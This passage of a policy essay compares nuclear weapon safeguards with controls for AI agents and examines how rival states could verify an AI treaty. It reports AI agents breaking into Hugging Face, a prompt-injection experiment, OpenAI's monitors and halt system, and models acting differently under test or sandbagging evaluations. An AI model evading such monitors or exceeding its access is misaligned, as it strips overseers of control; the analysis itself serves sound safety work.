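Whether leaders attack depends on what they expect from AI, even if they are wrong. Mueller, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, thinks beliefs about AI matter more for deterrence than the actual rate of progress. RAND's Burdette and Demelash examined the variables that affect the danger in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, concludes from their work that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. This creates a dilemma for people who advise governments, because explaining how powerful AI might become could also make leaders more willing to attack.

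*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) identifies a similar problem in the argument for racing. If superintelligence would give the United States a decisive military advantage, and states put their survival first, then China has a strong reason to stop the project. A government cannot consistently expect to gain such an advantage and also expect its rival to accept this calmly.

Secrecy could make an attack more likely. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) models states that decide whether to build up their military power. If rivals can see a build-up clearly, the threat of preventive war deters it and peace holds. If they can't, a state may be tempted to arm in secret, and its rivals may attack without conclusive evidence that it is arming. AI falls between the two cases, because rivals can see the data centres but not what the models can do.

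Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage, in their chapters of the same RAND collection, disagree about whether a faster race would reduce the danger. Kreps thinks the most dangerous period is the uncertain one before advanced AI arrives, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage expects a fast race to produce accidents and misuse as states and companies cut corners. The commitment problem partly supports Brundage, since a sudden shift in power leaves less time for concessions, but Kreps's point about openness fits Debs and Monteiro's results.

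Evidence from 2026 suggests that neither the US nor the Chinese government was close to a preventive attack at the time. Mazarr reports that US officials and AI company leaders assumed they were ahead and could stay there. Most accounts of official Chinese thinking agreed that experts there did not think China was approaching a point of deep strategic disadvantage. They saw a gradual competition in which putting AI to use mattered as much as having the best model. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* adds that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. Mueller suggests that China might even be content to let the United States get there first, then copy the technology and put it to better use.

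These are outsiders' accounts, and officials' private views may differ. Mazarr also wrote before the break-ins by AI agents that summer and METR's November report of rapid gains in AI research ability. He acknowledges that views could change if a single, profound threshold appeared. A government that had dismissed superintelligence for years might then have very little time to decide how to respond.

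## Nuclear locks and command rules as a model for AI

Nuclear-armed states have developed locks, codes and rules to keep control of their own weapons, and some researchers now want militaries and AI companies to copy these methods. The methods should work well against forged orders and stolen access, but less well against an AI agent that looks for its own way around a barrier.

### Always and never

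A nuclear weapon must work whenever an authorized person orders its use, and it must never explode at any other time. Engineers call this the *always/never* problem. The two demands conflict because a lock that keeps out a thief also keeps out a crew that has lost the code. US doctrine calls for nuclear command to be "assured, timely, secure, survivable, and enduring", according to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. Most of these requirements are about ensuring that the weapon works when ordered.

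Around 1960 the Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness. A combination of devices can sometimes increase both. Suppose each officer fails to carry out a genuine order 1% of the time and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of trying to launch without an order.

| Rule | Genuine order fails | Unauthorised launch |
|---|---|---|
| One officer acts alone | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
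| Two officers, and both must act | 2% | 1 in 100 million |
| Two officers, and either can act | 0.01% | 1 in 5,000 |
| Three officers, and any two must act | 0.03% | 1 in 33 million |

Requiring any two of three officers is better on both counts than relying on one. But these invented figures depend on officers making mistakes independently, and people who share a bunker and the same false information may make the same mistakes.

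### Locks, codes and keys

Some safety features prevent accidental nuclear explosions. A bomb's core sits inside a shell of ordinary explosive, which has to go off evenly to compress it. In a *one-point safe* design, a fire or bullet that sets off the shell at one spot will not cause a nuclear explosion. The American standard requires the chance of a nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT to be less than one in a million.

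The detonators also need electricity. A *strong link*, a switch that can survive a crash, keeps power away from them. A *weak link* is a part of the firing circuit that fails early in a fire, before the strong link can give way. *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004) describes the signal that closes the strong link and lets power through, a pattern of 24 ones and zeros that an accident is very unlikely to produce. There are about 16.8 million possible patterns, but a damaged wire carrying 1,000 random bits a second would still produce the right one every 4.7 hours on average, so the switch locks up at the first wrong bit. The pattern isn't secret, because its only purpose is to prevent accidents.

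A *permissive action link* (PAL) is a coded lock that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Nobody can arm the weapon without the code, whether they are a thief, an ally or the weapon's own crew. President Kennedy ordered PALs in June 1962. *When your security is too secure* traces the order to worries about the countries that hosted American weapons and about enemy troops overrunning the bases. Recent codes have six or 12 digits, and entering too many wrong codes disables the weapon permanently. If a lock allowed ten guesses at a six-digit code, a thief would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of opening it.

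Crews also need to know whether an order is genuine. The president carries a card with codes that prove his identity, and the order reaches the crews as a coded message that they compare with sealed codes in a safe. These checks stop an impostor from ordering a launch. There is also a two-person rule to prevent an officer from launching alone. In the bunkers that control American Minuteman missiles, the key switches are too far apart for one person to turn them all, and an immediate launch requires action from a second bunker.

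### What accidents and lapses showed

In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell from it. One went through most of its arming steps on the way down. A single low-voltage switch, still in the safe position, prevented an explosion. Switches of that kind had failed in other accidents. Designers later adopted strong and weak links, partly because crushed or burning wires can let power bypass an ordinary switch.

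One-point safety has a better record. Bombers crashed at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and near Thule in 1968, and the ordinary explosive in six bombs went off, scattering plutonium but causing no nuclear explosion. Six cases are too few to confirm odds of one in a million, so engineers also rely on physics and laboratory tests.

A second person helps most when they think independently. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, American ships were harassing a Soviet submarine, and its captain reportedly wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be aboard, is said to have talked him out of it. In 2007, crews at an American air base loaded six nuclear missiles onto a bomber by mistake and flew them to another state. Several people had skipped checks that would have revealed the error, and nobody noticed for about 36 hours.

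Military officers resisted the locks because they resented the suggestion that they could not be trusted, and feared that locks would make weapons less reliable. According to Bellovin, generals accepted the locks when they saw that they could place locked weapons nearer the front line. Some American weapons in Greece or Turkey still had no locks in 1974. That year, the army and air force of one of those countries apparently faced off over American weapons.

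Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, said that the Air Force had set the launch codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros, but the Air Force has denied it. *The secret code is 00000000* (Bellovin, 2004) points out that these codes belonged to the launch controls, not to permissive action links (PALs). If Blair was right, officers who wanted to be sure the missiles would launch when ordered had disabled a safeguard against unauthorized launch.

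### When machines replace soldiers

Bellovin reports that the United States offered PAL technology to the Soviet Union in 1971, but the Soviets preferred "people watching people who watched still other people". The military, the KGB and a political officer shared control of Soviet weapons. In *Single points of failure in military AI command*, an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, Torges (2026) considers what happens when machines replace people in these roles.

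An army turns a broad order, such as taking an island, into thousands of smaller ones. At each level, people can question an order, delay it, or refuse it if it is plainly unlawful. Automation removes these people, starting at the lowest level. A pilot who directs a group of drones has no human wingmen who might hesitate. A "mothership" drone that divides a task among a swarm can replace that pilot, and other agents could replace the officers above. A corrupted order would then reach the whole force without going through anyone who might object.

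Torges writes that the threat could come from an outside hacker, an insider staging a coup, or an AI system that makes a catastrophic mistake or pursues its own aims. The risk grows well before a force is fully automated, because it depends on how few points of control cover a decisive share of the weapons.

Soldiers have carried out many terrible orders, so human refusal is an unreliable safeguard. But the more people who have to pass an order on, the more likely it is that someone will question it. If ten commanders each had an independent 30% chance of questioning a suspicious order, there would be a 97% chance that at least one did. Ten copies of one AI model would be much more likely to react alike.

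### The AI counterparts

Torges draws three kinds of safeguards from nuclear practice. *Integrity of command* ensures that a force acts only on genuine orders, *containment* limits the damage one compromised point can cause, and *soundness of command* provides checks on the person at the top.

An AI agent can use a digital signature to check that an order is genuine, as a missile crew does with authentication codes. The sender's computer uses a secret number, the private key, to calculate a signature from the order. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if even one character of the order has changed. Bellovin suspects that the need to authenticate PAL codes led American codemakers to invent digital signatures, though he found no proof.

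Ordinary software has to make this check, because an agent reads its instructions, web pages and emails all as text and may mistake a sentence in an email for an order. *Where the check lives* (2026) criticises a test version of Anthropic's coding agent for labelling some messages as trustworthy but relying on the model to respect the labels.

Developers could give an agent narrow permissions, such as access to read one folder for one hour, much as a PAL code unlocks only one group of weapons. *Where the check lives* reports an experiment from Peking University in which researchers planted 75 malicious instructions for agents to find. With a conventional list of forbidden actions, 46 of the attacks succeeded. With narrow permissions issued outside the model, three did, or 4%. Allowing for chance, the true rate could be from about 1% to 11%. The protection also raised the agents' average time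 from 145 seconds to 316, so developers have reason to worry about delays, much as the generals worried about readiness.

Limiting failed attempts would help against persistent agents. In the earlier example, an agent that could try each of three barriers 200 times had a 65% chance of getting past all three. If each barrier locked permanently after five failures, the chance would fall to about 1 in 8,500. But an enemy could then disable the system by deliberately failing five times.

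**Limited reach and different models.** Dividing a force among several agents limits what one of them can do, but copies of the same model may all fail in the same way. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) calls this "algorithmic monoculture". Suppose two models check every order and each misses 10% of the corrupted ones. If their mistakes are independent, 1% of corrupted orders get past both, but if half of each model's misses come from a shared weakness, about 5% do. Models from different developers may still share weaknesses, since developers often use similar data and methods.

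*The Digital Battle Staff* cites research in which errors grew 17.2 times faster in decentralised teams of agents than with a single agent, but only 4.4 times faster in teams with a central coordinator. A coordinator may therefore prevent ordinary mistakes, but it may also become the single point of failure that worries Torges. Limiting the coordinator's permissions is a reasonable compromise.

### Following one corrupted order

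In a hypothetical force, one AI coordinator passes orders to ten subordinate agents, each in charge of 100 drones. A hacker wants the drones to attack a neighbouring country.

The hacker sends a message that appears to come from the commander. Without safeguards, the coordinator divides the order into ten parts, the agents below it assign the targets, and all 1,000 drones launch.

If orders need a signature, the coordinator's software rejects a hacker's forged order. The hacker might then take over the coordinator and use it to send validly signed orders to the agents below it. But the coordinator's permissions this week cover only reconnaissance, and releasing weapons requires a code from two officers, so the drones can take off but cannot fire.

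If the hacker has obtained that code too, containment limits the damage. With ten separate coordinators instead of one, the hacker controls only 100 of the 1,000 drones. A monitor that runs on a different model may detect the strange order, and an officer can then halt the drones. At 150 kilometres an hour, they would fly about 1.5 kilometres during a 35-second delay, the longest that OpenAI allows for its own halt system.

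The table shows how the result depends on where the bad order comes from.

| Source of the order | Signed orders | Narrow permissions and limited reach | Central halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider with a forged message | Block it | Limit the damage if the forgery gets through | Works if someone notices in time |
| Corrupted coordinator | Let it through | Block it or limit the damage | Works if someone notices in time |
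| Commander entitled to give it | Let it through | Do little, because the commander can usually change the limits | Works only if someone else can use it |

### What companies and governments have done

OpenAI adopted several of these measures after its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes network barriers designed to prevent one compromised service from providing a route to the internet. The company also removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced standing privileges (access that stays open when nobody needs it). By November it was training models offline and automatically stopping any job in which a model reached the internet, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

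OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central way to halt research jobs. Whenever a job requests more output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission. Staff or a monitoring system can withdraw that permission, which stops the output within 35 seconds. A Chinese report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), explains that the delay occurs because the software briefly stores recent permissions. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the software rejects requests until Control Room is working again.

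This design puts preventing unauthorised action ahead of ensuring that the system always works when needed. A company can tolerate losing a day's research, but an air-defence network that shut down whenever its control centre failed would give an enemy a good reason to attack the control centre. In *UNTYING THE OODA LOOP*, White (2026) argues that commanders should set limits and automatic circuit-breakers for military AI before fighting starts. Commanders would also have to decide what a halted weapon does next, since a drone can't just stop in mid-air.

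The 35 seconds start only when a person or monitor decides to stop the job. Under rules announced in August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff then had 30 minutes to either confirm a false alarm or pause the work. If both steps took the full time, the halt would account for only 1% of the delay. The monitors described in November could also pause a job directly, which would save much of that hour. But they still have to detect the problem, and OpenAI missed the Hugging Face attack for eight days.

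OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the model activity it covers. If a company monitored half of its model activity, its compute use would rise by about 10%. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI has not disclosed what share of activity it monitors and will not charge customers for the monitoring. The article also quotes OpenAI's earlier finding that monitoring a model's written reasoning "does not eliminate all misbehavior".

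OpenAI also wants structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Ideally this would be a *safety case*, an evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* concedes that such arguments are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity. Nobody can yet give a figure for an AI agent comparable to the one-in-a-million standard for bombs.

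The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, recommends *fail-safe reviews* for nuclear forces. These are regular, independent examinations of everything that might lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. One such review, in the United States in the early 1990s, recommended coded controls for submarine missiles, and the navy had them by 1997.

NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls for new reviews in every nuclear-armed state. Earlier reviews could assume that systems behave largely as designed and that testing can validate them, but AI may invalidate both assumptions. NTI wants reviewers to examine intelligence, targeting and cyber operations as well as the launch decision. NTI (2025) had earlier interviewed 32 experts and reported concern that keeping a human in the loop may not be enough. A review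 cannot force a government to fix the problems it finds, but it can show officials where their systems use AI, which they may not know.

### Where the comparison fails

Bellovin advises security engineers to find the one path an attacker must take and block it. In a bomb, that path is the power supply to the detonators. For an AI agent, the closest equivalent is the supply of computing power, which it needs for every step. Control Room blocks that path on OpenAI's research computers, but it could not stop a stolen copy of the model running elsewhere. A running agent may have many routes to the same harm, including unintended ones, such as the internal service OpenAI's agents used to reach the internet.

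An agent also can't stay locked for its whole life as a bomb can, because it is useful only while it acts. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, checking each one for 30 seconds would take a person more than eight hours, so a two-person rule would occupy two people full time for one agent. The rule is practical only for a few dangerous actions, such as releasing a weapon or deleting backups, and people have to identify those actions in advance.

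Nuclear safety devices work partly because a bomb can't plan. A fire will almost never produce the right 24-bit pattern by chance, but an intelligent attacker could look it up. Permissive action links (PALs) are designed to stop an intelligent attacker, but one outside the weapon. An AI agent can be both what the lock contains and the attacker trying to open it, so developers need to retest their barriers whenever they train a more capable model.

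None of these devices stops someone entitled to give orders from giving a bad one. In the United States, the two-person rule binds the crews but not the president, who alone can authorise nuclear use. *Nuclear Launch Authority* says the defence secretary transmits the order and cannot veto it. Torges expects leaders to welcome integrity of command and containment, which protect their control, and to resist checks on the orders they give. The history of PALs partly supports this, because Kennedy wanted the locks and the officers below him objected. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that machines replacing soldiers could obey a single person, and signed orders would make that obedience more reliable.

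## Verifying an agreement between rival states

Locks, permissions and signed orders help a state control its own AI, but they don't let a rival find out what that state is building. Two states that agreed to limit AI would each want proof that the other was complying, because a state that complied alone could fall behind.

A simple agreement might bar each state from starting a training run above 10^26 operations without notifying the other. To check compliance, inspectors would need a list of each state's chips and data centres. They would then have to count the chips, confirm where they are, find out what they are computing, and search for any missing from the list. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how to do this for projects that use thousands of chips for months.

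### Declaring and counting the chips

Under the New START treaty, the United States and Russia exchanged data on their missiles, bombers and bases twice a year, gave each missile its own number and notified each other when they moved one. Each country could also inspect the other up to 18 times a year. At a missile base, the inspectors picked one missile and the hosts opened its front end so the inspectors could count the warheads, which stayed covered.

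Under an AI agreement, each state could declare its data centres and the serial numbers of the chips in them. Inspectors could then visit, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says this could start immediately if governments let the inspectors in.

Inspectors can also check what leaves a factory. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned a class of missiles, and American inspectors spent 13 years at the gate of a Soviet missile plant in Votkinsk to check that no banned missiles came out. They could inspect any vehicle large enough to carry part of an SS-20, one of the banned missiles. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

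Advanced chips also come from few factories, fewer than two dozen in 2023 according to Ansari (2026) in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. But checks at factory gates would miss chips that companies have already sold. The INF Treaty was also easier to check because it banned the missiles completely, so a single SS-20 anywhere would have proved a violation. AI chips would stay legal, so finding one would prove a violation only if it was missing from the register.

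### How many checks are enough

Inspectors can check a random sample of chips, as they do with uranium cylinders. If a share f of the declared chips is missing, the chance that n random checks find at least one gap is:

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of the declared chips are missing, 300 random checks have a 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, chance of finding at least one missing chip. The table applies this formula to a state that has declared a million chips. The last column is for chips with the practical speed of a leading 2023 chip.

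| Chips missing | Checks for a 95% chance of finding a gap | Time for the missing chips to do 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (1%) | 300 | 10 months |
| 1,000 (0.1%) | 3,000 | 8 years |
| 100 (0.01%) | 30,000 | 80 years |

With a limit of 10^26, a few hundred checks would catch any theft large enough to matter soon. If the two states lowered the limit to 10^24 to account for better training methods, 100 chips could reach it in ten months, and inspectors would need 30,000 checks.

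The formula holds only if the list is complete, the inspectors choose at random, nothing moves during the inspection, and a check always reveals a missing chip. A state could cheat by violating any of these conditions, most easily by leaving chips off the list, since sampling declared chips can't reveal undeclared ones. It could also move chips from an inspected site to the next one on the inspectors' route. New START dealt with the same problem for missiles by requiring the host to stop moving them soon after inspectors named a base.

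A cheating state could also replace stolen chips with dummies. If a dummy fooled inspectors nine times out of ten, checking 300 chips would have only a 26% chance of exposing the theft of 1% of the chips. Four such inspections a year would raise that to 70%, provided the inspectors' mistakes were independent.

### Confirming where the chips are

AI chips are harder to track than missile silos because a chip can be moved in a suitcase, while a silo stays where satellites can see it. One solution is to estimate a chip's location from how quickly it replies to a server. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server times the round trip. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes ten milliseconds or less, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Using several servers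 can narrow the area further. A slow reply is only weak evidence that a chip is far away, because ordinary network delays also slow replies.

Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, assessed the method as a way to catch smugglers. It found that timed signals, backed by physical inspections, were the best option but had significant shortcomings. The signals would mostly give investigators leads. A state that extracted the key from a chip could answer the signals from anywhere, and states have better laboratories for extracting keys than smugglers do.

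### Confirming what the chips are doing

Suppose a state declares a data centre with 100,000 chips. Over 90 days, the chips provide 9 million chip-days, enough for about 3 × 10^26 operations. The state hands over a record of every job, and inspectors verify how 95% of the chip-days were used. The other 450,000 chip-days could hide a training run, but it would stay within the limit, at about 1.6 × 10^25 operations, or 3.9 × 10^25 if the state ran its chips at their full theoretical speed.

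Researchers call this *compute accounting*. Like accounting for nuclear material, it gets harder as the total grows. Seven such data centres would have enough unverified computing time between them to hide a run of 10^26 operations. A stricter limit also needs far more precise accounting. To rule out a run of 10^24 operations in a single data centre of this size, inspectors would have to verify 99.7% of its computing time.

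Inspectors can verify a training run by repeating part of it. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training. Inspectors choose intervals at random, repeat the training from the copy saved at the start of each, and check whether the result matches the next copy. If the developer had faked 1% of the intervals, repeating 300 would give inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one fake. With 10,000 intervals, the repeats would take 3% of the original compute. For a run of 10^26 operations, that is about 1,000 chips for three months. Shorter intervals would reduce the compute needed. The harder problem is finding a computer that both states trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order", because the computer would hold the developer's model and data.

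Baker and colleagues describe three technical layers of verification:

- **Features built into the chips** could record what each chip does. They offer the most detail, but the inspecting state has to trust a chip that its rival's industry may have designed.
- **Network taps** would copy the data passing between chips, so that inspectors could compare it with the declared job. Engineers could add some versions to existing data centres.
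- **Sensors such as power meters** would show how hard the chips are working. Inspectors would combine the readings with repeated calculations.

The other three layers rely on people: protected whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues consider the six layers largely independent and think that each, fully developed, could verify compliance on its own. If each independently had a 50% chance of catching a violation, all six together would have a 98% chance. But a cheating state could weaken several layers at once. For example, whistleblowers, interviews and chip features would all be less likely to expose a project on a military base with loyal staff and domestically made chips.

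The rule covers training, so inspectors have to distinguish it from running finished models for users. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. The operators in those tests were not trying to hide anything, and nobody has systematically tested the method against operators who are. Training also looks more like ordinary use than it once did, because in reinforcement learning a model spends much of its time writing answers for a program to grade.

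Inspectors could instead make large training runs impractical by limiting the connections between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside. At ten megabits a second, sending a one-terabyte update to a model over the slow link would take nine days, but the same link could carry text to about 4,000 users at 300 characters a second each. Inspectors would not need access to the developer's code. However, researchers are learning to train models with much less communication between chips. The computers that trained INTELLECT-1 were on several continents and needed to combine their work only once every 38 minutes. Developers can also compress the updates, so inspectors might have to keep tightening the limit until it interfered with ordinary use.

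### Searching for undeclared chips

These checks are useless if a state has a large undeclared data centre. Nuclear treaties relied on satellites to find undeclared sites, and the parties agreed not to interfere with each other's satellites. The 1991 START treaty also required each side, on request, to open the roofs of some mobile-missile shelters and display the launchers.

A secret data centre with 32,000 chips would draw about 40 megawatts and release nearly all of it as heat, which infrared satellites might detect. A state could hide the data centre beside an aluminium smelter that uses several hundred megawatts, or inside a declared data centre for weather forecasting. Investigators would therefore also look for purchases of chips, transformers and cooling equipment. Scher and Thiergart think tracking chips from the factory is more reliable than searching for buildings. Tracking works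 until a state can make advanced chips in a secret factory.

Someone working on a secret project might also report it. If the project employs 200 people and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, there is an 87% chance that at least one will. If careful selection cuts each person's chance to 0.1%, the figure falls to 18%. It also falls to 18% if each person's chance stays at 1% but the project needs only 20 people because AI agents do most of the work. Automation could therefore weaken a verification method that Baker and colleagues regard as ready to use.

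A state could also divide the work among many small sites. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much stricter treaty that would ban training above 10^24 operations, require monitoring of training above 10^22, and allow no more than the equivalent of 16 leading 2023 chips at any unmonitored site. A state hiding 32,000 chips in groups of 16 would need 2,000 sites, each drawing about 20 kilowatts. Satellites would not detect them, but the chips alone would cost about $1 billion at 2025 prices, and thousands of people might have to keep the secret.

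According to Ansari, developers have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models are far smaller than frontier models, and it is unclear whether the method can keep up with frontier training. A strict treaty would face a more immediate problem, because a run of 10^24 operations needs only about 320 chips for three months, which could be split into 20 groups of 16.

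### Judging whether a model is dangerous

Notice of a training run is useful mainly because it lets the other state ask whether the resulting model is dangerous. Inspectors could confirm they were testing the right model by running it inside a protected part of the chip that records which weights and code have been loaded. They could then check that the developer released the same weights.

Knowing what the test result means is much harder. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) concludes that techniques for examining a model's inner workings are not yet good enough to verify those workings to another party. Tests of behaviour can miss abilities that a better prompt would bring out, and agents may act differently if they recognise a test. A state could also train a model to fail a particular test, then restore the ability later with a little more training.

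Governments have begun testing models at home. In May 2026 the US government signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed another approach in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He promised outside evaluators the kind of continuing access that employees have, which he considers the key step in making a company's commitments verifiable. Evaluators who watch a model's training can notice things that a test of the finished model would miss. But China would have little reason to accept the word of American evaluators, so the method would help a treaty only if each country admitted evaluators whom the other trusted.

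### Openness and secrecy

Every check reveals something about the state that allows it. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this often prevents agreements, because monitoring good enough to expose cheating may also expose weaknesses that a rival could use in a war.

Nuclear inspectors found ways to check one fact without learning other secrets. The INF Treaty banned the SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, and the two could look the same from outside. They carried different numbers of warheads, so inspectors could tell which missile was in a container by measuring the neutrons coming through it, without opening it. Britain held mock inspections at its own sensitive sites in 1988 and 1990 to test whether it could prove compliance without giving secrets away.

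Verification is riskier in some ways for AI than for nuclear weapons. An inspector who copies a model's weights has the whole product, unlike one who examines a warhead. A list of data centres would also help a rival plan sabotage, a serious concern if states already expect attacks on their AI projects.

Inspecting code gives much stronger evidence of compliance than metering power use, which proves little, but it also exposes much more about the work being done. Researchers hope to avoid this trade-off by having a machine examine the secrets and report only whether the state has complied. In one version, a trusted AI system inspects the data, gives a one-line answer and then has its memory wiped. The two states would first have to agree on an AI system that neither could secretly influence, but developers currently cannot fully verify even their own models.

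Some devices would also give one state power over another. Ansari discusses chips that slow down or stop unless an authority renews their licence. Such chips would help enforce a limit, but governments that import them would be unlikely to accept a foreign off-switch in their data centres. Requiring several governments to approve each shutdown might make the idea more acceptable, though nobody has designed such a system in detail.

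### Which methods are ready

Ansari sorted 20 hardware methods by readiness and found that the most useful ones for a treaty tend to be the least developed. The table combines his ratings with assessments by Baker and colleagues and by Scher and Thiergart.

| Readiness | Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Usable now | Counting chips, cameras and visits | Inspectors need access |
| | Satellites, power records and intelligence | They show activity better than its purpose |
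| | Interviews and whistleblowers | Loyal staff may lie or keep quiet |
| Needs development | Timed location signals | A state might extract the chip's key |
| | Network taps and repeated calculations | No large computer that both sides trust |
| | Counters and secure records inside chips | Years to design and spread |
| May not work | Recognising training from power use alone | A state can disguise its work |
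| | Limits on connections between chips | Training needs less and less communication |
| | Proving a model safe from its inner workings | The science is too immature |

Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one kind of secure add-on for existing chips in under two years. For features built into new chips, Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the chips to spread. Governments could insist on such features while chipmaking remains concentrated, which he expects to last until some time between 2032 and 2036. A programme that began in 2027 and took the full eight years would finish in 2035, near the end of that range.

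Chips do not have to be tamper-proof, because even a powerful state would struggle to open and alter thousands of them one by one, and inspectors could check a sample for damage. Ansari is more worried about a hidden flaw added in the design or at the factory, because every chip in the batch would have it.

### Pilots and government programmes in 2026

IFP, an American policy institute, estimated in August 2026 that barely 50 people in the world were working on technical AI verification. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* (2026), Tom Milton, who runs the British engineering firm Amodo, counts only about 15 full-time engineers in the field and puts total spending so far at under £15 million.

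Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two pilots. Amodo is building a system that taps the network in one rack of Nvidia H200 chips and repeats some of the calculations. Lucid Computing, a startup, has fitted monitoring devices to racks of H100 chips and invited a government-funded team to try to defeat them. That team controls the test plan and publishes its failures as well as its successes. Both projects are useful, but a rack is thousands of times smaller than the data centres a treaty would cover. Amodo also has a commercial interest in the field.

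IFP wants the US government to help lead a consortium that would build test sites, offer prizes for beating the safeguards and construct a fully verifiable data centre. It also wants DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to fund prototypes. As of August, these were only proposals, and IFP had found no organisation with a mandate to get the technology ready. If states wanted a deal before the technology was ready, IFP expects they would have to rely on intelligence agencies and intrusive inspections.

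After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, the Chinese government announced that the two countries would hold official talks on AI. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that Washington had issued no matching statement and that disputes over access and verification could derail the talks. In September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) welcomed. A hotline doesn't verify what each side chooses to report, but it could help officials settle a false alarm. In November, Chinese and Western researchers published a joint study of verification options, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which concludes that practical arrangements still need research and testing.

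Nuclear history suggests that joint tests can help before a treaty takes effect. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare methods of estimating the size of an explosion. Two treaties limiting nuclear explosions had gone unratified since the 1970s, and both entered into force in 1990.

### Is the problem as manageable as nuclear verification?

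The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that, even on pessimistic assumptions, states could verify many AI agreements without speculative new technology and, with serious effort, could verify rules for data centres within a few years. Baker and colleagues found a plausible solution to every practical obstacle they identified, though many of these solutions are still unbuilt and untested. Scher and Thiergart add that physical access can often replace missing technology.

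Nuclear inspections could also miss violations. New START let inspectors count the warheads on at most ten missiles a year in each country. Ten random checks would have had a 65% chance of finding a missile with extra warheads if 10% of a country's missiles carried them, and a chance of under 10% if 1% did. The two governments accepted this risk because a small violation would not have changed the balance between them, and satellites would probably have revealed a large one.

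Fujimoto and Benz make the opposing case in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. Nuclear inspectors used physical measurements, such as neutron counts, that trained experts on both sides could check against an agreed standard without relying on a theory of what the missile might do. Experts have no comparable measurement that would reveal a harmful AI system before it did harm.

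That objection is decisive against a rule such as "train no dangerous models", but much weaker against the rule on large training runs. Chips, electricity and time are physical, and inspectors from two hostile states could agree on how to measure them. However, the rule limits only the size of a training run, which is a rough guide to the danger. For the largest projects, verification looks about as manageable as it was for nuclear weapons, provided governments grant similar access and pay for the missing tools. If a few hundred chips are enough to do serious harm, inspectors would need to find objects much smaller than a missile in far more places, and no nuclear treaty sets a precedent for that.

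## Agencies, licences and treaties

Nuclear institutions are better at discovering that a state has broken an agreement than at stopping a determined government, and an AI agency modelled on them would have the same weakness. National regulators have more power because they can shut down companies in their own country.

### International control

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan for nuclear energy to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mining onward, and license the rest. States that broke the rules would face punishment that no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States, then the only state with atomic bombs, would give them up once the system was working.

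The Soviet plan would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could inspect Soviet factories, and the Soviet Union refused to give up its veto. The American plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and abandon its bomb project while the United States still had bombs. The UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the American plan in December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet consent.

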